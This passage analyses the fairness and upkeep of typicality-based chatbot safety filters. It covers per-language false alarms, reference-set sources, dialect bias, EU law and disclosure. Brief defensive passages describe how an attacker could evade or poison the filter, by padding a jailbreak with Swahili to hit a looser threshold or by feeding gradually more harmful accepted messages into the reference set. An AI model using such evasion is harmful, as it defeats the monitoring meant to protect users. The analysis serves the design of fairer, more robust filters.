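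Counting false alarms separately for each language would expose the problem. Software can identify most widely used languages, and 50 harmless Swahili messages would be enough to notice a false alarm rate near 98%. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 7.6% from one of 3% would take several hundred messages. False alarms on English dialects are easier to miss because the same software would usually label them all as English.

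### Unusual people and risky people

Fairness researchers have studied this problem in outlier detection more generally, often with data about people. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) points out that the majority's habits may define what counts as mainstream behaviour, so a detector may flag minority groups more often. It proposes a fairer version of an existing method that detects outliers slightly less well.

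*FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020) distinguishes statistical minorities, the rare data points that an outlier detector is designed to find, from societal minorities, which are groups defined by traits such as race, sex or age. Operators use the detector because they hope that unusualness indicates risk. When membership of a small group makes people unusual without making them riskier, the detector flags them unjustly.

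Their simulation isolates the effect of group size by generating two groups and making one progressively smaller. As that group shrank, its outlier scores rose, and the detector flagged its members more often relative to the larger group. A Swahili speaker is in the smaller group's position when the reference set contains 20 Swahili texts and 40,000 English ones.

Shekhar and colleagues add that when reviewers have limited time, flagging one group too often leaves too little time to check everyone else. In the example above, reviewers who could read only a tenth of the flags would spend nearly half their time on harmless Swahili. If developers then train a guard model on the reviewed messages, Swahili will make up a far larger share of the training data than of the traffic, and any mistakes in judging it will carry over to the new model.

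Davidson and Ravi, in *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection*, audit a detector's past decisions by searching for combinations of protected characteristics that explain who was flagged. For a chatbot filter, the equivalent search would look for a simple description, such as "written in Swahili", that covers many of the flags but little of the traffic. Such an audit can find a disadvantaged group that nobody thought to check, if the data include the relevant characteristic.

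### Equal flag rates

Shekhar and colleagues' own detector, FairOD, tries to flag the same share of each group. It starts from a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, and it treats inputs that the network rebuilds badly as outliers. Training minimises a sum of three penalties:

L = α · L_rebuild + (1 − α) · L_parity + γ · L_order

L_rebuild measures how badly the network rebuilds the data. L_parity measures how strongly outlier scores correlate with group membership. L_order penalises changes to the ranking within each group, so that the network can't equalise the groups by flagging people at random. The settings α and γ control how much each penalty counts.

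On average across six datasets, FairOD improved the paper's measure of equal flag rates ninefold over the unmodified detector, with comparable accuracy. One dataset had 3,982 tweets, a fifth of them in an African-American dialect, and treated abusive tweets as the outliers. Detecting abusive tweets is closer to safety filtering than the tasks in the other datasets, which covered subjects such as credit and income. However, the detector used features of the tweets rather than their distance from a separate collection of safe text.

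Flagging the same share of messages in every language can still produce unequal false alarm rates. Suppose a filter must flag 1% of messages in each of two languages, and 0.9% of messages in the first are harmful but only 0.1% in the second. Even if it ranked every harmful message above every harmless one, it would flag about 0.1% of harmless messages in the first language and 0.9% in the second. Speakers of the second language would face about nine times the false alarm rate because fewer of their messages were harmful.

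Equal false positive rates across languages and dialects are a better aim for a safety filter. An operator can measure these rates using only harmless examples, so this aim suits a filter whose builders want to avoid collecting harmful ones.

### The cost of separate thresholds

The simplest way to equalise false positive rates is to give each language its own threshold. Shekhar and colleagues discuss a similar approach, where a detector ranks each group separately and flags the same fraction of each. They object that the system must then know a person's group whenever it makes a decision, and that using this information is unlawful in many settings, including employment. Their own detector, FairOD, uses group membership only during training.

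Setting different thresholds by language is less troublesome than setting them by race, because the filter can identify the language from the message and there is an obvious technical reason to use it. Dialect is more sensitive than language because it often indicates a person's ethnicity or region, and identifying it would also mean guessing at those, often from a sentence or two.

Separate thresholds also require data. By the ranking argument described earlier, an operator needs at least 99 harmless texts per language that the filter did not use as references to guarantee a false positive rate of at most 1%. Fifty languages would require nearly 5,000 texts and people able to check them. Separate thresholds for 20 subjects in each language would raise the total to about 99,000. Shekhar and colleagues avoid combining characteristics in this way because it produces many small groups, which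 can make learning unstable.

A looser threshold can also let harmful text through. Suppose harmless English messages have an average distance of 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and harmless Swahili messages have an average of 95 with a standard deviation of 8. If both follow a bell curve, a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 72 for English and 114 for Swahili. An English jailbreak with a distance of 90 would be well over the English threshold. If its sender added so much Swahili that the filter classified the message as Swahili, it could pass under the Swahili threshold.

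Many Swahili speakers mix English into their messages. If the operator applied the looser threshold only to messages written entirely in Swahili, the English threshold would again apply to these speakers' harmless mixed messages.

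## Who chooses the reference set

Swahili text is far from a reference set only if the people who built the set left Swahili out. They seldom do this deliberately, since most builders reuse collections that other people made for another purpose, but by choosing a collection they still decide whose requests count as normal.

Ganguly and colleagues chose the Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant datasets as the reference set for T3. The datasets' creators released them in March and April 2023 to teach language models to follow instructions, not to define which text is safe.

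### Who wrote the examples

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca* by starting with 175 examples that people had written and having OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce more in the same style, which gave them 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500. About 13,000 of T3's reference prompts come from Alpaca, so a third of the filter's sample of typical text is one model's variations on 175 examples. Taori and colleagues also barred commercial use of Alpaca, so a company that wanted to sell a filter like T3 might have to replace that third.

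The staff of one software company, Databricks, wrote the Dolly dataset. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company asked its 5,000 employees for questions and answers, summaries, creative prose and anything else that might be useful to a model. Databricks says the result was more than 15,000 records, in English, from thousands of employees.

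OpenAssistant had the widest range of authors. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) describes a collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, nearly all from more than 13,500 volunteers. Most of the messages are in English or Spanish, and the paper attributes the large Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning. Hindi had no similar publicity, which may help explain why it is almost absent from the later release that T3's language test used.

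Kilcher and colleagues also surveyed the contributors through the project's Discord channel and got 270 replies. They report that 89.1% of respondents were male and that the median age was 26. The respondents were only about 2% of the volunteers, and the most active volunteers were probably over-represented. But a small number of active volunteers wrote much of the text, so the survey may describe the person who wrote a typical message better than it describes the typical volunteer.

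Volunteers rated one another's messages, and moderators could delete them. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that some messages that were not toxic may have been deleted for poor grammar. A moderator who deleted messages for that reason would have removed some written by people still learning the language, and perhaps some in dialect.

Hardly anyone wrote these prompts because they needed the answer. An employee or volunteer who has to invent a useful question is unlikely to paste in forty lines of a weather station's log. This may be one reason the thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set using Dolly flagged so many prompts from real users.

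### Choosing training data by its likeness to Wikipedia

Developers of language models have long used a similar method to choose training data. Much of the data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of spam and repeated text, so developers keep the pages that most resemble a collection they trust. Researchers have studied whose writing this method discards.

CCNet, a system that Guillaume Wenzek and colleagues at Facebook published in 2019, identifies the language of each page and measures the page's perplexity with a small model trained on Wikipedia in that language. It then sorts the pages by perplexity into three equal groups, and a developer can discard the group least like Wikipedia. CCNet is therefore a typicality filter with Wikipedia as its reference set, but it selects training data instead of blocking users.

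For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI used a classifier instead. It learned from word counts to tell trusted text from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The trusted text consisted of Wikipedia, books, and web pages from Reddit posts that other users had voted up. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and OpenAI kept the page if a random number exceeded 1 − s. With the distribution OpenAI chose for that number, the chance of keeping a page was

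P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

OpenAI's filter always kept a page with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a page fell to about 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0. OpenAI let a few low-scoring pages through so that the training data would include some text unlike the trusted collections. A safety filter with a fixed threshold blocks all text that it scores as too unusual.

In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues examined whose writing this filter scored highly. They rebuilt the filter and used it to score articles from high school newspapers across the United States. School newspapers suit the question because their writers are about the same age and do similar kinds of writing. The researchers could also use each school's location to compare its articles' scores with census data on the surrounding area.

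The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a larger school or from a wealthier, better educated or more urban ZIP code. Its scores did not match other plausible measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or whether a book had won a literary prize. The study doesn't show that the filter detected wealth itself, because a ZIP code describes a neighbourhood rather than a student, and schools in different places may write about different subjects. Whatever the cause, students at small rural schools would tend to get lower scores.

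In the later paper *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Thirteen gave web pages labelled as AAL lower average scores than pages labelled as White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their reference texts, so a formal reference set doesn't always lead a filter to score a dialect lower.

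The labels make this result less certain. An automatic classifier assigned them, and Deas and colleagues used only pages that it gave at least a 0.8 probability of being AAL. When three AAL speakers checked pages from another web collection, C4, they found features of AAL in fewer than a third of the pages above that threshold. Many of the misclassified pages were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so the filters may have been rejecting lists as well as a dialect.

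A language can also be excluded before anyone measures how closely its text resembles Wikipedia. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language-identification programs are unreliable on minority dialects and on languages with little written text. Even when a program identifies a language correctly, the Wikipedia in that language may be too small to train a good perplexity model.

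People who choose a reference set may select for features they haven't noticed. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a quality classifier that used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions, as its example of good text. Texts in OpenOrca are shorter than ordinary web pages, so the classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. Removing the long texts from OpenOrca did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the web pages used for comparison were equally short. A filter with a similar bias might flag the weather-station owner's message for its length alone.

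Text chosen for its quality isn't necessarily safe either. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that a quality filter based on OpenWebText, a copy of the web pages OpenAI chose through Reddit, removed 45% of all sentences but only 30.7% of those that other methods classified as harmful. Sentences classified as harmful were therefore at most about 0.68 times as likely to be removed as other sentences (0.307/0.45), so removal was mild evidence that a sentence was harmless.

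### Typical as a description and as a norm

"Typical" can mean what most text is like or what text ought to be like, and Ganguly and colleagues use it in both senses. Their argument from information theory concerns how often different kinds of text occur, but they want to model text from "safe and intended use", and somebody has to judge which text qualifies. Messages full of swearing may be common on a service without being what its owner intended.

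People mix the two senses without noticing. In 2017, the psychologists Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked some participants for the average amount of various things, such as television watched in a day. They asked others for the ideal amount and others for the normal amount. The normal amount usually fell between the average and the ideal.

A curator who picks "normal" requests could easily let their ideal influence what they count as normal, as Bear and Knobe found people do, though they did not study people choosing text. Suppose 10% of a service's harmless messages contain swearing, and the curator would prefer that none did. If the curator's idea of normal is 4%, swearing will be two and a half times as common on the service as in the reference set. Harmless messages that contain it will then tend to look more unusual than they are.

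The people who built T3's source collections were not trying to describe ordinary use. Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, said of Dolly, "We're trying to show the model how to behave." OpenAssistant, in its guidelines, asked volunteers to write polite, concise and friendly answers but diverse and challenging prompts. A filter that used those answers as its reference set might therefore flag a correct answer for being curt.

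An operator can use a random sample of real traffic or a curated set, and each has a drawback. A random sample reflects what users do, including any harm that is common in the traffic. A curated set can exclude that harm, but the intended false positive rate then holds only for text as clean as the examples the curator chose.

### Upkeep

A reference set goes out of date, even if it was adequate when the builders chose it. T3's three main sources date from early 2023, so the filter treats anything people began to ask about later as atypical unless somebody adds it to the set.

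The cheapest source of new examples is traffic that the filter has already accepted, but the error from leaving out blocked messages then grows with each update. Suppose a filter starts by flagging 1% of harmless messages. Every month the operator rebuilds the reference set from accepted messages and sets a new threshold that flags 1% of those. If the order of messages by distance stays the same, the share of harmless traffic that the filter flags after t rebuilds is

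1 − 0.99^(t+1)

The share is about 12% after twelve rebuilds, although every monthly calibration showed 1%. The operator might notice the extra flags but mistake them for a rise in attacks. Reviewing a random sample of all messages, including blocked ones, would reveal the mistake and supply the missing examples.

Harmful text in the set causes the opposite error. If the filter measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, five harmful texts on one subject are enough to make the next such text look typical, even in a set of 40,000. Kilcher and colleagues warn that OpenAssistant may still contain unsafe messages despite moderation, and Ganguly and colleagues blame profanity in the safe examples for T3's failure on hh-rlhf. An attacker could also add harmful text deliberately. If the operator automatically adds accepted messages to the set, the attacker can send a series of messages,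 each slightly more harmful than the last.

Cleaning the reference set with a list of forbidden words can remove text in a dialect along with harmful text. The creators of C4 used such a list, and Deas and colleagues found that it removed about 8% of all pages but 37% of those that a classifier labelled as African American Language (AAL). Annotators still judged 28.9% of the remaining AAL texts they assessed to be inappropriate for a language model to write.

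Adding dialect text from the web to the reference set can misrepresent the dialect. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with AAL features in the filtered version of C4 were probably not by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. A monitor that uses a reference set built from such pages could accept these imitations as typical and still flag native speakers' own writing.

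### Who could decide

The company that develops a filter understands its encoder and sees attacks on many services, so it is well placed to keep harmful text out of the reference set. A business that runs a chatbot for toxicologists knows better than the developer what its customers legitimately ask, and could add several hundred of their questions. But a business has little reason to spend money on examples in a language that only one customer in 200 uses.

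Users know what they meant and how people around them write, but consulting them doesn't produce a single answer. Deas and colleagues asked three annotators, all AAL speakers with some training in linguistics, to judge texts. They measured the annotators' agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written a text, but only 0.19 on whether it was appropriate for a model to write and −0.02 on whether it reinforced a stereotype.

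Recruiting a broad group is also difficult. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) aimed to collect feedback on chatbots from a diverse group of people, but its sample still had too many White, Western and educated participants and included only English speakers. The people most likely to encounter false alarms on Swahili text could take part only if they also spoke English.

A regulator knows the least about any one service, but it can compare many of them and demand figures that companies would rather keep private. It would be less suited to choosing the reference texts, because a government that controlled them could make its critics' vocabulary look unusual without openly banning any words.

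A workable arrangement would let the developer supply a basic reference set and the business add texts on its own subjects. Users could contest flags, and a regulator or independent auditor could check the error rates. Somebody would still have to review texts that users submit before adding them, because attackers could submit texts too.

### What EU law covers

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also look for biases and consider the setting in which people will use the system. These requirements would address many of the problems with reference sets, but they normally don't apply to a filter on a general chatbot, because "high-risk" mainly covers safety components of certain products and uses such as hiring, exam marking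 and credit scoring.

Article 10 could apply if the filter were part of a high-risk system, such as a chatbot that screens job applicants. But the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and a simple nearest-neighbour filter only stores its reference texts. A company might argue that such a filter has no training data, in which case the rules would cover only the data used to test it. That argument would be weaker for T3, which fits a statistical model to measurements of its reference set.

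The Digital Services Act gives people some of the rights that the weather-station owner would want. A hosting service that restricts a user's content as illegal or contrary to its terms must give reasons and disclose any use of automated tools. Online platforms, which make users' content available to the public, must generally also handle complaints, and they can't let software alone decide them. The complaints rule doesn't normally cover a filter that blocks a private chat, because the chat isn't public. The duty to give reasons covers such a filter only if the chatbot counts as a hosting service, which is open to dispute.

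Both duties could apply to a social network that used a typicality filter on public posts. Distance alone would be a poor reason to give the user, because it isn't illegal for a post to differ from 40,000 other texts, and most services' terms don't forbid it.

The largest platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. This comes close to requiring false positive rates by language, but it doesn't cover Swahili, dialects, or most private chatbots.

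### Labellers choose too

Guard models also depend on somebody's idea of acceptable text. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the participants whose judgments helped train a chatbot to follow rules all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and 81% were White. Deas and colleagues also cite research in which people's prejudices led them to label AAL as toxic too often. A guard model trained on such labels would learn to flag harmless AAL as harmful.

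A typicality filter may still need these labellers. A builder who adds labelled unsafe answers to improve the score, as in Kadadekar's audit, has to choose the safe texts and also decide whose judgment of harm to use.

A reference set is in some ways easier to inspect than a guard model. An auditor can count its languages, search it for sensor logs and look up the texts nearest to a flagged message. An operator can correct a gap by adding text, as in the 20-example Swahili repair, whereas a guard model usually needs retraining.

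Finding the gap is harder, because reading 40,000 prompts at ten seconds each would take about 111 hours, and the reader might still not notice a missing subject. The encoder's training data also affects every distance, so two filters with the same reference set but different encoders can disagree. A guard model's labels often follow written rules about what counts as harmful, which a person can read in a few minutes and dispute. A reference set contains only examples, so a user who disagrees with a flag has no written rule to dispute.

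Anyone can read a public dataset such as Alpaca, but outsiders may lose the ability to inspect the reference set when an operator tries to make it representative. A set built from last month's customer conversations would contain names, illnesses and other private details, so the operator may be unable to publish it.

### What outsiders need to know

An operator can disclose a lot about a reference set without publishing its texts. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets for electronic components. A template from Microsoft has questions about why the dataset exists, who made it and on whose behalf, who paid for it and what its examples represent.

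A typicality filter's datasheet should name every source and give the number and dates of the texts from each. It should say how the builders removed harmful text and whether they added messages that the filter had already accepted. It should also count the texts in each language instead of just listing the languages, because an operator could list Hindi after including only fourteen Hindi messages, which would give the filter little information about typical Hindi text.

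Outsiders also need false positive rates, measured at the threshold in use, for each language and, where possible, each dialect and major subject. Each rate should come with the number of texts used to measure it. If a filter flags none of 50 harmless Swahili messages, its false positive rate for Swahili could still be nearly 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmless messages with none flagged.

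T3's paper names its sources, but it gives no false positive rate for any language or group of users. Rates for dialects would be the hardest to obtain because the automatic labels that Deas and colleagues checked were so often wrong. An operator would need harmless text from people who speak the dialect and agree to its use. Publishing the rates would reveal much less to an attacker than publishing the reference set, which would let the attacker measure a message's distance before sending it.
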